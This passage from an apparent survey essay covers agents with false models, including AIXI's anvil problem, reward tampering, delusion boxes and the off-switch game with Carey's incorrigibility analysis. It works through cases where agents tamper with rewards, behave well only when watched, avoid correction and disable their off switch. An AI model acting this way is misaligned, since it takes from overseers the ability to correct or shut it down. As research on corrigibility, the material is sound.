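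With the points at (0, 0) in the data, Bayes' rule favored needlessly complicated curves, even though those points lie exactly on the correct line. As the sample grew, the favored curves became even more complicated, and the resulting predictions of y were poor. Without those points, Bayes' rule worked very well. In a variant with one large but finite model, it eventually converged on the flat line, but needed far more data than it would have if the model had been true.

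This happens because Bayes' rule favors hypotheses that give the data a high probability, which isn't the same as predicting y with a small error. A mixture of many wiggly curves that all pass close to (0, 0) makes precise predictions there and vague ones elsewhere. This resembles the real noise better than any single curve does, so the mixture scores better than the flat line. Grünwald and van Ommen conclude that the excellent score causes the bad predictions.

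Their repair is to make the agent learn more slowly, by raising the probability of the data to a power η (eta):

$$P_\eta(h \mid e) \propto P(h)\,P(e \mid h)^{\eta}$$

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the agent ignores the data. Their method, SafeBayes, chooses η from the data, and chose about 0.4 for a sample of 100 points. In their experiments it did much better than Bayes' rule when the model was false and hardly worse when it was true. They caution that work is still needed to find out whether the problem occurs in real data. SafeBayes also can't raise the probability of a hypothesis whose prior is zero, because zero times any power of P(e | h) is still zero.

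Those results come from simulations, but Grünwald and Langford had already proved something similar for classification in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*. Their task is to predict a label that is either 0 or 1. The set of classifiers contains one good classifier, which is wrong 20 percent of the time, and infinitely many bad ones, each wrong nearly 36 percent of the time. The bad classifiers are always right about easy examples and do no better than chance on hard ones.

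There are so many bad classifiers that one of them will have been right about every example so far by luck. Bayes' rule gives it more weight than the good classifier, which has made its usual mistakes. With more data, the lucky classifier will make mistakes too, but by then another bad one will have a perfect record. The agent's error rate therefore stays near 36 percent, however much data it gets. This happens because the agent falsely assumes that a classifier's error rate is the same for easy and hard examples.

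The data contain the information needed to do better. Grünwald and Langford show that a simple alternative rule, which limits how much weight a classifier's record gets according to the classifier's prior, gets as close as desired to the best error rate in the class. The failure here therefore comes from combining Bayes' rule with a false model.

### The best predictor can be a bad guide to action

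Even an agent that reliably finds the hypothesis closest to the truth, as measured by relative entropy, may make bad decisions based on it. Relative entropy measures how well a hypothesis predicts the data the agent receives, but a decision may depend on something those data contain little information about.

Suppose the delivery robot passes an old footbridge every day but has never crossed it. It has two hypotheses about the building:

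| | Ordinary sensor readings are normal | Crossing the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| **Hypothesis A** | 99 percent of the time | harmless |
| **Hypothesis B** | 98 percent of the time | fatal |
| **The truth** | 99 percent of the time | fatal |

Neither hypothesis is true, but B is right about the only thing that matters. After 10,000 readings, of which 9,900 were normal, the odds of A against B have changed by a factor of

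$$\left(\frac{0.99}{0.98}\right)^{9900} \times \left(\frac{0.01}{0.02}\right)^{100} \approx 3.5 \times 10^{13}$$

Suppose the robot started with even odds between A and B, that crossing the bridge saves time worth 1 unit of utility, and that destroying the robot loses a billion units. The robot now calculates an expected loss of about 0.00003 units from the danger, so it crosses. A more cautious prior would only delay this. If the robot had started with odds of a million to one in favour of B, it would still consider A more probable by now, and every further thousand readings would multiply the odds in favour of A by about 23.

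Those readings weren't evidence about the bridge, but the robot treated them as evidence because each of its hypotheses combined a claim about readings with a claim about the bridge. If the robot had another hypothesis, C, which also predicted 99 percent normal readings but said the bridge was fatal, the readings could never favour A over C. With equal priors, the robot would keep assigning about a 50 percent chance that the bridge was fatal, and would stay off it.

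An engineer who knew about the bridge could easily add hypothesis C, but adding a hypothesis for every combination of facts in advance is harder. Forty yes-or-no questions about the world have about a trillion combinations of answers, and a machine much smaller than its world can't list them all. It can store each question separately and treat the answers as independent, but independence is another assumption that may also be false.

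### Actions that produce their own evidence

The readings in the bridge example would have been the same whatever the robot believed. More often, an agent's beliefs affect its actions, which affect what it sees. A false model can then lead the agent to choose actions that produce evidence for that model.

Esponda and Pouzo, who are economists, developed a general theory of this situation. They call an agent's behaviour a Berk-Nash equilibrium if it meets two conditions. The behaviour is the best available according to the agent's beliefs, and those beliefs are confined to the hypotheses that come closest to the truth on the data that the behaviour produces. For a single agent that chooses action a with probability σ(a), the distance of a hypothesis θ from the truth is

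$$K(\sigma, \theta) = \sum_a \sigma(a)\, D\big(Q(\cdot \mid a) \,\|\, Q_\theta(\cdot \mid a)\big)$$

where Q gives the true probabilities of each action's results and Q_θ gives the probabilities according to θ. Actions that the agent never takes have a weight of zero, so a hypothesis can be wildly wrong about them at no cost. The main theorem is that if Bayesian agents who act on their beliefs settle into a stable pattern of behaviour, the pattern is a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

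Random exploration can correct many false beliefs about untried actions, if the agent survives it. But it doesn't help when every hypothesis the agent considers is false. Esponda and Pouzo illustrate this with a story from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about an instructor who praises good performances and criticizes bad ones. In Esponda and Pouzo's version, a student's two performances are independent, so feedback has no effect. The instructor doesn't consider this possibility and assumes that the second performance will equal the first, plus some effect of her feedback, plus noise.

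If a teacher criticizes every below-average performance, the students she criticizes start on average 0.8 standard deviations below the mean, and their next performances are, on average, at the mean. She concludes that criticism adds 0.8 and, by the same reasoning, that praise subtracts 0.8. She therefore starts to criticize some fairly good performances too, say those up to one standard deviation above the mean. The students she praises then fall by 1.5 on average, and those she criticizes still improve by 0.3, so the apparent advantage of criticism grows from 1.6 to 1.8. Only the damage to her reputation from criticizing good work keeps her from criticizing more. As that damage approaches zero, she ends up criticizing everyone, even though she has tried both praise and criticism all along and seen the results of both.

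In other cases, the agent never settles on one action. Esponda and Pouzo describe a seller who can charge $2 or $10 and sells an average of 34 items at the low price and 2 at the high price. The low price is better because it brings in $68 on average, against $20. The seller correctly assumes that average sales change with price along a straight line, but considers only lines less steep than the true one.

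- If the seller always charges $2, the closest line predicts those sales perfectly, but also predicts 10 sales at $10, for a revenue of $100. So the seller raises the price.
- If the seller always charges $10, every line that fits those sales predicts a revenue of more than $50 at $2. So the seller lowers the price.

The only equilibrium is a mixture in which the seller charges $10 about one time in 36. The seller would keep returning to the bad price despite having plenty of data about both prices.

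In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply the theory to language models. They attribute sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users who are wrong, to a model of people that can't separate approval from accuracy. On this account, agreeing earns approval, which counts as evidence that agreeing was correct. They argue that changing the rewards may therefore fail, and that developers should instead design what a system is able to believe. They report that experiments on six model families, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5 Nano, matched the theory's predictions. This is only indirect evidence for the explanation, because a chatbot that had simply learned to imitate agreeable people might behave the same way without having such beliefs or choosing the best reply based on them.

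### The reply that every useful model is false

Statisticians can reply that they have always worked with false models (Jewson quotes George Box's remark that "All models are wrong"), and that applied statistics would hardly work if misspecification were usually disastrous.

A false model can still lead to the right decision. Esponda and Pouzo consider a worker who decides how hard to work under a progressive income tax. The worker wrongly believes that the tax on an extra dollar is the same at every income. Under their assumptions, the worker chooses the best amount of work anyway, because experience teaches them the correct tax on an extra dollar at their actual income, and the decision depends only on that. A worker who instead mistakes the average tax rate for the tax on an extra dollar underestimates that tax and works too hard.

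Learning theory also offers guarantees that don't require a true hypothesis. Define an agent's loss on an observation as minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to that observation. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, proves that on any series of observations whatever, a Bayesian's total loss exceeds that of any hypothesis i in its class by at most

$$\ln\frac{1}{w_i}$$

where w_i is the prior weight of that hypothesis. This is the same expression as in the theorem for realizable worlds, and the proof uses the same step, but now the hypothesis can be false. Sterkenburg compares the idea to an argument by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who held that nobody can prove that induction will succeed, but that one might prove that it succeeds whenever any method does.

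This guarantee is useful when the class contains a hypothesis that is good enough for the purpose. If one of a weather service's models forecasts rain well, the service can expect to do almost as well as that model, even if none of its models captures the true laws of the atmosphere. Its forecasts also don't change the weather, and one bad forecast doesn't prevent it from making the next.

An agent that predicts almost as well as its best hypothesis can still predict badly if all its hypotheses are bad. The agent with the fair coin never falls more than 0.7 nats behind the better of its two hypotheses. But after 5,050 heads and 4,950 tails, it is about 554 nats behind someone who knew the coin was fair, and the gap grows with almost every batch of flips.

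The footbridge shows a more serious limitation, because the guarantee holds there in full. During the 10,000 ordinary readings, the robot predicts better than hypothesis B and builds up a lead of about 30.5 nats. Then it crosses the bridge, which collapses. The robot had given this a probability of about 1 in 3.5 × 10^13, so it loses 31.2 nats in one step, while B loses nothing. The robot ends up ln 2 (about 0.7) nats behind B, which is exactly the limit the theorem allows. The theorem adds up losses on predictions, so a long run of slightly better routine predictions can offset one fatal mistake. Such a guarantee protects an agent only if its mistakes are recoverable and the score it minimizes gives rare disasters appropriate weight.

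The comparison also takes the series of observations as given. It compares the robot's predictions with B's predictions of what happened after the robot crossed the bridge. A robot that acted on B would have stayed off the bridge and had a different future, which the theorem doesn't compare with the first. The rule that Grünwald and Langford recommend has a related restriction. It approaches the best classifier for any source of examples, provided that each example is drawn independently from the same source. An agent that changes its surroundings as it learns doesn't get examples like that.

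Applied statistics also succeeds partly because statisticians check their models. Someone who had fitted the two-hypothesis coin model would notice that about half the flips were heads and throw the model out. Jewson describes a more systematic check, sensitivity analysis, in which analysts change the model slightly and see whether their conclusions change. Both corrections come from outside the hypothesis class. A designer could build such checks into a machine and let it add new hypotheses when the old ones fit badly. Infra-Bayesianism takes a different approach and makes each hypothesis a whole set of probability distributions. But checking the fit catches only errors that show up in the data. Hypothesis A predicted 99 percent normal readings, and 99 percent of the readings were normal, so it would have passed every such test until the robot stepped onto the bridge.

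## Would a machine that believes it stands outside the world protect itself?

Unlike the robot on the footbridge, which was wrong about the bridge, a machine can also destroy itself because it is wrong about itself. The standard example is the anvil problem. In it, engineers run AIXI on an impossibly powerful computer, give it a camera and a robot arm, and reward it for scientific discoveries. It does so well that they let it design its own experiments, and it drops an anvil on its own computer to see what happens.

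AIXI isn't computable, so none of the programs it uses as hypotheses contains AIXI's computation. Such a program can describe the anvil and the computer's metal case in perfect detail. But it treats AIXI's choices as inputs from outside, so it can't represent them as being computed inside the case and ending when the anvil lands. Bensinger speculates that if dirt on the lens has often spoiled AIXI's view, it might instead expect to see better without the camera. If its body has been clumsy, it might expect to lift heavier things without it.

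### Three signs of a defect

Bensinger lists three signs that AIXI models itself incorrectly. One, which he calls immortalism, is that AIXI expects its observations to continue whatever happens to its hardware. This expectation leads to the anvil problem.

Another sign is preference solipsism, which means that AIXI values only what reaches its inputs. It is indifferent between two worlds that give it the same rewards, whatever happens to everyone else. This gives it a motive to tamper with its rewards. AIXI's own standard is total reward, and by that standard tampering isn't a mistake, but dropping the anvil is, because a smashed computer receives no reward.

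The remaining sign is a lack of self-improvement. AIXI's formula leaves out upgrades, as it leaves out damage, because it assumes that AIXI will pick the best action at every later step. Suppose the delivery robot plans with this formula, although its slow processor finds the best route on only 60 percent of trips. The robot has 100 trips left, and each trip by the best route earns 1 unit. A new processor costs 5 units and would find the best route 90 percent of the time, so the upgrade is worth 30 − 5 = 25 units. But the formula counts 100 perfect trips with or without the upgrade, which gives the upgrade a value of −5 units, so the robot declines it.

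An anonymous AIXI specialist on the forum pointed out that AIXI chooses perfectly, so it has no use for a better processor. The formula is therefore correct for AIXI but wrong for any machine that only approximates it. An agent may also need to change itself for reasons other than improvement. For example, another robot might trade only with a machine that first rewrites its own code so that it has to keep its side of the bargain. AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI that limits the length and running time of its programs, can't make this commitment because it can't alter its own code.

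### Could AIXI learn to avoid the anvil?

The specialist also denied that AIXI needs a concept of death. For an agent that cares about rewards, an end to all observations is no different from a screen that stays black forever with a fixed, low reward. The programs AIXI considers include some that produce this output, so AIXI only has to learn which actions lead to that outcome, though like any other learner it might learn this too late.

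Bensinger answers with an argument about simplicity, written as a dialogue with an imaginary defender of AIXI. He argues that for any program that reproduces everything AIXI has seen so far and then sends blanks forever, there is a shorter program that sends the same images and then continues in the same way. If the switch to blanks takes 20 extra bits, AIXI's prior favours the shorter program by about a million to one. The defender replies that a simple program could well continue the sequence 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 with 2, 0, 0, 0. Bensinger responds that AIXI's experiences before the anvil won't look like a countdown, because every blackout and every punishment in its past will have ended.

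This argument gives permanent darkness a low but nonzero probability, so evidence could still overturn it. It also isn't a theorem, and it fails for some programs. One such program simulates the physics of the laboratory and sends AIXI whatever signal comes out of the camera's cable. When the simulated anvil crushes the camera, the signal stops, so the program sends blanks. It would need an extra rule to keep sending pictures of the laboratory. Whether AIXI would settle on a program like this depends on what it has experienced, and neither side of the forum debate proved whether it would.

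A more practical proposal is to train AIXI as parents train children. A person lowers its reward whenever it lifts the anvil or goes near a cliff, and relies on AIXI's great ability to generalize. Bensinger has several objections:

- AIXI would learn to predict what its trainers consider dangerous, so it would have no reason to avoid a danger that they are likely to miss.
- Small punishments near the edge of a cliff don't rule out a large reward at the bottom, and AIXI might jump to find out.
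- AIXI could notice that punishments come only when a trainer's hand is near the button, and go to the edge when nobody is there.

He accepts that a large enough expected punishment, about as big as all the reward AIXI could still earn, might keep it from jumping. But avoiding that punishment might then dominate the rest of its behavior.

These objections apply to any machine that learns about danger only from a trainer's rewards. A machine that knew its computation took place inside the case would have a reason to avoid the anvil even after the trainer had left.

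### Mistakes that an agent can make only once

Another commenter argued that the anvil problem has little to do with how an agent represents itself. Trial-and-error learning works in ergodic environments, where no mistake is permanent. Early work on AIXI avoided the difficulty by assuming such an environment. If some mistakes are fatal, a learner needs prior knowledge or supervision, whatever it believes about itself.

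A robot can have accurate beliefs about what it is and still destroy itself. Suppose a robot knows that it is a physical object and that a falling anvil would destroy it. It finds an unmarked lever, which it thinks has a 99.9 percent chance of opening a useful door, worth 10 units, and a 0.1 percent chance of releasing an anvil above its head, worth −1,000 units. The expected gain is 9.99 − 1 = 8.99 units, so it pulls the lever. If the anvil falls, the robot is destroyed because it didn't know what the lever did.

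The same commenter pointed out that people start as intuitive dualists and revise their views. Even people who believe in souls know that drugs and head injuries affect how they think. In a later discussion, someone else noted that people who can't feel pain often injure themselves badly, even though they know they have bodies. This suggests that people's safety depends partly on a built-in punishment signal, which engineers could also give to a machine.

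Bensinger replied that nobody has experienced their own death, yet people avoid dangers that evolution never prepared them for. They see what happens to others and conclude that it could happen to them. He thinks AIXI can't do this. If one AIXI sees an anvil crush another, it observes a machine that none of its hypotheses can fully describe, and it has no reason to conclude that the same could happen to itself.

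If he is right, this failure does come from dualism. A robot that pulls an unmarked lever lacks information, but a robot that has watched anvils crush five identical robots and then tries an anvil on itself has the information and can't use it. One of Bensinger's readers doubted that AIXItl would make this mistake. The reader suggested putting several AIXItl machines in a room with mirrors, and with cables that let each read the others' observations and rewards. The shortest program that explains these data might compute every machine in the room the same way, including the one running the program. If an anvil then fell on one machine and the others read garbage from its cable, they would have a reason to avoid anvils. Another reader objected that AIXItl is too large to fit in its own hypothesis class, and so is any copy of it. But a program might predict what happens to a crushed machine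 without simulating all of that machine's earlier computation.

### Learning from brain surgery

Cole Wyeth, Hutter's co-author, later defended AIXI on the same forum with a more precise argument. Hutter had always insisted to him that AIXI wouldn't drop the anvil, because people who believed in souls had mostly done fine. They disagreed for some time before they traced the disagreement to different assumptions about what AIXI does after something has interfered with its choices.

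In a thought experiment, engineers attach an electrode to AIXI's computer. Whenever the current is on, AIXI's calculation comes out as "left" but the arm moves right. One version of AIXI keeps a record of the actions actually sent to the arm and treats them as given. This version is like a player whose friend has taken the game controller for a while and played badly, since the player learns nothing about the rules of the game from the friend's bad choices. Wyeth concedes that this version may eventually destroy itself.

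Another version ignores that record and uses its past observations to recalculate what it would have chosen. If it can see its arm, it finds that whenever the current was on, it chose left but the arm went right. AIXI can learn this regularity like any other.

Wyeth proved a theorem about the recalculating version. Let μ be the world, let f be the rule by which tampering changes the agent's actions, and let μ_f be the same world with the tampering counted as part of it. If π is AIXI's policy and π_r is the recalculating version, then

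$$V_{\mu}(f \circ \pi_r) = V_{\mu_f}(\pi)$$

The left side is the expected total reward of an agent whose choices f alters. The right side is the expected total reward of an intact AIXI in a world that applies f to its actions. They are equal because, whether f belongs to the agent or to the world, past observations determine a choice, f changes it, and the world responds to the changed action. A crushed computer is the extreme case, in which f overrides every later choice.

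Wyeth argues from this that an AIXI that had undergone some careful, harmless surgery would work out the physics behind f, infer that an anvil would permanently interfere with its actions, and leave the anvil alone. The theorem doesn't prove this last step. It shows only that the recalculating version copes with tampering as well as AIXI copes with any other feature of its world. It also assumes that f changes actions but leaves the record of observations intact, so it doesn't cover a case Bensinger had raised, in which the tampering makes AIXI forget the tampering.

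The theorem also leaves open whether such a machine would improve itself. A machine that approximates AIXI might come to see its past poor choices as a kind of tampering that more computing power would reduce, but Wyeth couldn't prove that it would. He also reported in 2025 that he couldn't find a solid formal proof of the opposite view, that AIXI can't work as an embedded agent, so he and Hutter set out to prove their own theorems.

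### Death as missing probability

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AIXI's mathematics already has a place for death. Some programs run forever without sending another observation, and no general method can pick them all out in advance. AIXI's class therefore has to include hypotheses whose probabilities for the next observation add up to less than 1. For a hypothesis ν, the shortfall is

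$$L = 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid \text{history and action})$$

where the sum covers every observation and reward e that the agent could receive next. If ν gives one possible observation a probability of 0.5, another 0.4, and all others zero, then L is 0.1. Martin and colleagues interpret L as the probability of death, because an agent that chooses its actions in response to observations can't act again if no observation arrives.

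Bensinger discusses extending AIXI to consider worlds that stop sending observations, but on this account the standard version already does. It still has no hypothesis in which the observations stop because its own computation has stopped.

Missing probability adds nothing to the expected reward. Martin and colleagues prove that the agent therefore behaves as if death were a state with a reward of zero forever. As a result, its attitude to death depends on where zero is on the reward scale. Suppose a robot has ten days left and can either stay on a ledge, where it earns 0.3 a day, or jump to certain death:

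| | Stay | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| **Original rewards** | 3 | 0 |
| **Every reward lowered by 1** | −7 | 0 |

With the original rewards the robot stays, and with the lowered rewards it jumps. In standard decision theory, lowering every reward by the same amount does not change behaviour. It does here because death is represented as missing probability, which has no reward to lower. If death were a state with its own daily reward, that reward would also drop by 1, and jumping would be worth −10, which is worse than −7.

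Martin and colleagues prove that if an agent already knows its true environment and its rewards are never negative, it avoids any action that means certain, immediate death, as long as another action has some value. If its rewards are always negative, it takes such an action whenever it can. They tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device, since the agent would have a motive to destroy itself once it was competent enough, but they add that a suicidal agent would also be a hazard.

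An engineer can prevent this reversal by adding an explicit death state and choosing a reward for it, without changing the boundary between agent and world. The reversal therefore doesn't come from dualism.

### What an agent learns by surviving

AIXI doesn't start out knowing its environment, so it has to estimate the risk of death from experience, which never includes its own death. Martin and colleagues compare a dangerous world with a safe twin. The twin gives the same relative chances to everything the agent could observe while alive, but never kills the agent. If the risk of death is p per day, then after the agent has survived t days, the odds of the dangerous world against the safe twin are

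$$\text{prior odds} \times (1-p)^t$$

A robot starts out thinking it equally likely that it faces a 1 percent daily risk of death or no risk at all. After surviving 500 days, it is 99.3 percent sure that it was never in danger. Martin and colleagues prove that these odds can never shift toward danger. They also prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk of death on the path it actually follows approaches zero, however dangerous the world is.

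It is less irrational than it sounds for a robot to treat its own survival as evidence that it is safe. If 500 robots are in safe buildings and 500 are in buildings with a 1 percent daily risk of destruction, about 503 will be left after 500 days, only three of them in dangerous buildings. A survivor that believes it is safe is therefore very probably right. A robot that started with odds of a million to one in favour of danger would have to survive about 1,375 days to reach even odds, and its chance of lasting that long in a dangerous building is about one in a million. Any Bayesian would reason this way, whether or not it was a dualist.

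Dualism could affect the agent's prior odds between a world where it can die and a world that makes an exception for it. The two worlds agree about everything the agent could observe, including what happens to other machines, so watching a hundred identical robots die doesn't change the odds. A robot that considered itself one machine among many would start with a very low probability for the exception. AIXI's prior odds depend on which world takes the longer program. If the exception takes extra bits, AIXI starts out cautious. Bensinger argues that death takes the extra bits, in which case AIXI starts out reckless and nothing it observes can correct this.

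AIXI's confidence that it will survive grows only when it takes risks and survives them. Martin and colleagues describe a world in which one action is always safe and another is a jump off a cliff. An AIXI that always takes the safe action learns nothing about whether the jump would kill it, so it can go on believing that the jump is fatal.

### Agents that know their code can change

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau study agents whose code is stored in the environment, which can read and overwrite it. They define a survival agent, whose utility at each step is 1 if its code is still the original and 0 otherwise, and compare it with an agent that maximizes reward.

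In the paper's simplest case, the only program that can replace the reward maximizer is a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and earns nothing. The reward maximizer can also set its own reward to 1 while still observing its environment accurately. It therefore earns 1 whenever its code is intact and 0 whenever it isn't. This is the same as the survival agent's utility, so the two agents behave identically if both know their environment.

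Ring and Orseau call this a "statement", not a theorem, and give "arguments" for it. They expect an agent that has to learn its environment to eventually behave in much the same way. Their agents are also only partly embedded, because an infinitely fast device outside the world runs the code. In later work, Orseau and Ring had the environment run the code as well.

Caring about survival can also stop an agent from learning. Ring and Orseau describe a world that deletes the survival agent's code for one step whenever the agent takes action 0, and then restores it. Once the agent considers this world probable enough, it never takes action 0 again, so it wouldn't find out if action 0 later became harmless.

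A machine that protects itself may be more dangerous to people than one that doesn't. The anvil problem mainly harms the machine, and Bensinger himself doubts that a dualistic agent could improve itself enough to become a dangerous superintelligence. Ring and Orseau's reward maximizer, by contrast, takes into account that its environment can rewrite its code, so it has a reason to stop that environment, which includes its engineers, from doing so.

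## What do false assumptions do to a machine's goals and its deference to people?

A machine with accurate beliefs about its own body can still pursue the wrong thing if its designers were wrong about where its reward comes from. In AIXI's formula, a reward arrives with every observation through a fixed channel, as if from outside the world. In a real machine, a sensor takes a reading, a program turns it into a number, and a memory cell stores that number. The machine may be able to affect all three.

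Suppose the delivery robot earns a reward of 1 whenever a pressure plate in an office registers the weight of a vase. The robot may find that a brick earns the same reward. The engineers falsely assumed that the reward measured deliveries, and this can happen even if all the robot's own beliefs are true. More learning makes the fault worse, because the evidence that bricks earn rewards is correct.

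### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau studied an extreme case, in which an agent can rewrite everything it observes. Every observation passes through a "delusion box" before reaching the agent, and each of the agent's actions includes a program for the box to run. At first the box leaves observations unchanged. Ring and Orseau asked which of four idealized agents would use the box to deceive themselves.

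A reward maximizer programs the box to output the highest possible reward, 1. Let P be the probability it gives to the existence of the box, and r the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), since no world pays more than 1. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, when

$$P > \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

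If honest work earns 0.5 on average, the threshold is two thirds. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become this confident.

A goal-seeking agent gets its utility once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and the utility halves with every step of delay. If the real work takes ten steps and the agent can use the box to fake the right observations in three, it does so once P exceeds 2^(3−10), or 1 in 128. A prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 for each observation it predicts correctly, so it has the box output something easy to predict, such as an endless row of zeros. Both agents stop observing the real world, while the reward maximizer changes only its reward.

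The knowledge-seeking agent wants observations that rule out as many hypotheses as possible. It wrote the box's program, so it can't learn much from the output, and it mostly leaves the box alone. Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be the best basis for a generally intelligent machine. But its goal doesn't include anything people want, so it might take a building apart to learn how the building works.

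According to the online reference entry *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky argued earlier that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, and so wouldn't do what its users tried to train it to do.

### Judging plans by the current goal

A machine can tamper with the program that computes its reward or with the information it receives. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, treat these as separate problems because a remedy for one doesn't necessarily fix the other. They cite experiments from 1954 as a real case of tampering with the reward program. Rats in these experiments could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centre of their own brains, and they pressed it so eagerly that they forgot to eat and sleep. A car would be tampering with the information if it found a bug in its GPS receiver and used it to appear to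 be at its destination without driving there.

Their main example is a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at time t is

$$R_t = \theta_{\text{diamond},t} \times (\text{diamonds in the area}) + \theta_{\text{rock},t} \times (\text{rocks in the area})$$

The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so the reward settings should be +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but by mistake they start out reversed. The agent can correct them by visiting the user's square, and it can also flip either setting by stepping on certain other squares. A standard reward maximizer sets both to +1 and collects everything.

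The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy in 2007, which is to have the agent judge its plans by its current goal. An agent that is planning at time k scores every future state S_t with the settings in force at k, not with those that will be in force at t:

$$\sum_t R(S_t;\,\theta_t) \quad\text{becomes}\quad \sum_t R(S_t;\,\theta_k)$$

The agent then gains nothing by making its future self easier to please. Similarly, someone who wants to finish a novel has no reason to take a pill that would make them content without finishing it.

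This removes the incentive to inflate the reward, but it can leave an incentive to resist correction. An agent that currently values rocks can foresee that after visiting the user it will start to collect diamonds. Its current values rate that future as bad, so it avoids the user and gathers rocks.

Everitt and colleagues describe another version that avoids this. It also judges plans by its current settings, but it plans as if those settings would govern all its later actions. It therefore has no reason to avoid the user's square, so it gets the correction and gathers diamonds. The agent is easy to correct because it plans on this false assumption. The same assumption led the delivery robot in the anvil discussion to neglect itself and decline a better processor.

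The result depends on further conditions, including that the reward program affects the world only through the agent's actions. A program stored in physical memory may not meet this condition, because others might be able to read it. An agent might then rewrite its own goal to convince a trading partner that it will cooperate. Everitt and colleagues also assume well-defined channels for actions and observations, so their proofs keep part of the dualistic model.

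Judging plans by the current goal also doesn't stop an agent from feeding that goal false information. In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four squares at a time, and its reward depends on how many diamonds it sees in the goal area. It can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera, and its unaltered reward program will reward the pictures as if they were real diamonds.

One answer, which Everitt and colleagues credit to the researcher Bill Hibbard, is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that has taped a picture of a diamond to its own lens still knows that no diamond is there. This works only if the beliefs are accurate and the reward program can read them. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* concedes that the agent needs an accurate model, but argues that an agent without one has simpler problems, such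 as trying to dry its hair with a pistol it mistakes for a hair dryer.

Reading the agent's beliefs is harder because its model changes as it learns. Suppose one model stores "90 percent sure that the diamond is in the area" as the pair (0.9, 0.1), and a later model stores the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward program written for the first model would encourage the opposite behaviour under the second, which is a small ontological crisis. An agent that foresees this change may have a reason not to improve its model.

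### A robot that is unsure what people want

A more ambitious proposal is to make the machine's goal whatever its human wants, which the machine has to find out. It treats rewards, orders and corrections only as evidence of what that is. Putting a brick on the pressure plate then gets the machine no closer to its goal, because the brick doesn't change what the human wants.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, applied this idea to shutdown. A robot is considering an action with an unknown value U to its human. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. A rational human who knows U lets it go ahead exactly when U is at least 0, so waiting is worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0. The robot's incentive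 to wait is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0) \ge 0$$

Suppose the robot gives a shortcut a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 and a 0.4 probability of being worth −10. Taking the shortcut at once has an expected value of 2. Waiting for the human to decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human will stop the robot if the shortcut is bad. So the robot leaves its off switch alone because the human's choice carries information about U, although nobody programmed it to obey. If the switch instead went off at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would disable the switch.

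People make mistakes, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered a human who sometimes makes the wrong choice, mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

Here π(U) is the probability that the human lets the robot go ahead, and π′ is how steeply that probability rises with U. C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is larger when the robot has more to learn and the human's choices track U closely. The second is what the robot loses by being overruled at random. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool is quite sure what it should do, and the toddler has poor judgment, so by this formula the car should ignore the toddler's attempts to turn it off.

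Making a robot as unsure as possible to get deference also makes it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the true uncertainty. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but reduced its usefulness, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

### When the hypotheses leave out the danger

The theorem assumes that the robot's beliefs about U are right, given what it has seen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left misspecification to future work. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, took it up and showed that a robot with a faulty model may ignore shutdown commands. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework in which a robot learns a human's goal by interacting with the human.)

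For example, suppose the robot thinks its action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 or +1 with probability 0.1, and that being off is worth 0. It also believes that the human signals correctly 95 percent of the time. The human signals "off". The right signal would have been "go on" in both cases, so the robot gives "off" a probability of 0.05 in each. The signal therefore doesn't change the robot's beliefs about the action's value, and the expected value stays at 9.1.

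However often the human repeats the signal, the robot concludes that the human has made another unlikely mistake. Even evidence for the +1 hypothesis couldn't help, because an average of +10 and +1 is never below +1. The robot is uncertain about its human's wishes, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend, but its uncertainty is misplaced because it considers only +10 and +1.

Now add a hypothesis that the action is worth −20, with a prior of 0.01, and reduce the others to 0.891 and 0.099. Under the new hypothesis, "off" is the right signal and has a probability of 0.95. Each independent "off" therefore multiplies the odds of −20 by 0.95/0.05 = 19:

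| "Off" signals | Probability of −20 | Expected value of the action | The robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 percent | 8.8 | goes on |
| 1 | 16 percent | 4.4 | goes on |
| 2 | 78 percent | −13.7 | stops |

Even if the prior is one in a million, the robot stops after five signals, but if the prior is zero, it never stops. This is the general problem of a truth outside the hypothesis class, and here the evidence the robot can't use is an order to stop.

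This repair works only if the signals are independent. A person who presses a button twice for the same reason has given little more evidence than with one press. The human may also get only one chance to press it. And a robot that would stop after two signals may still have an incentive to disable its off switch. If a single press turns it off, leaving the switch alone is worth about 8.55 to this robot, because the human would wrongly stop a good action one time in twenty. Disabling the switch is worth 8.81. The robot would prefer to keep the switch only if the bad outcome were worse than about −47.

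### Carey's game and some attempted repairs

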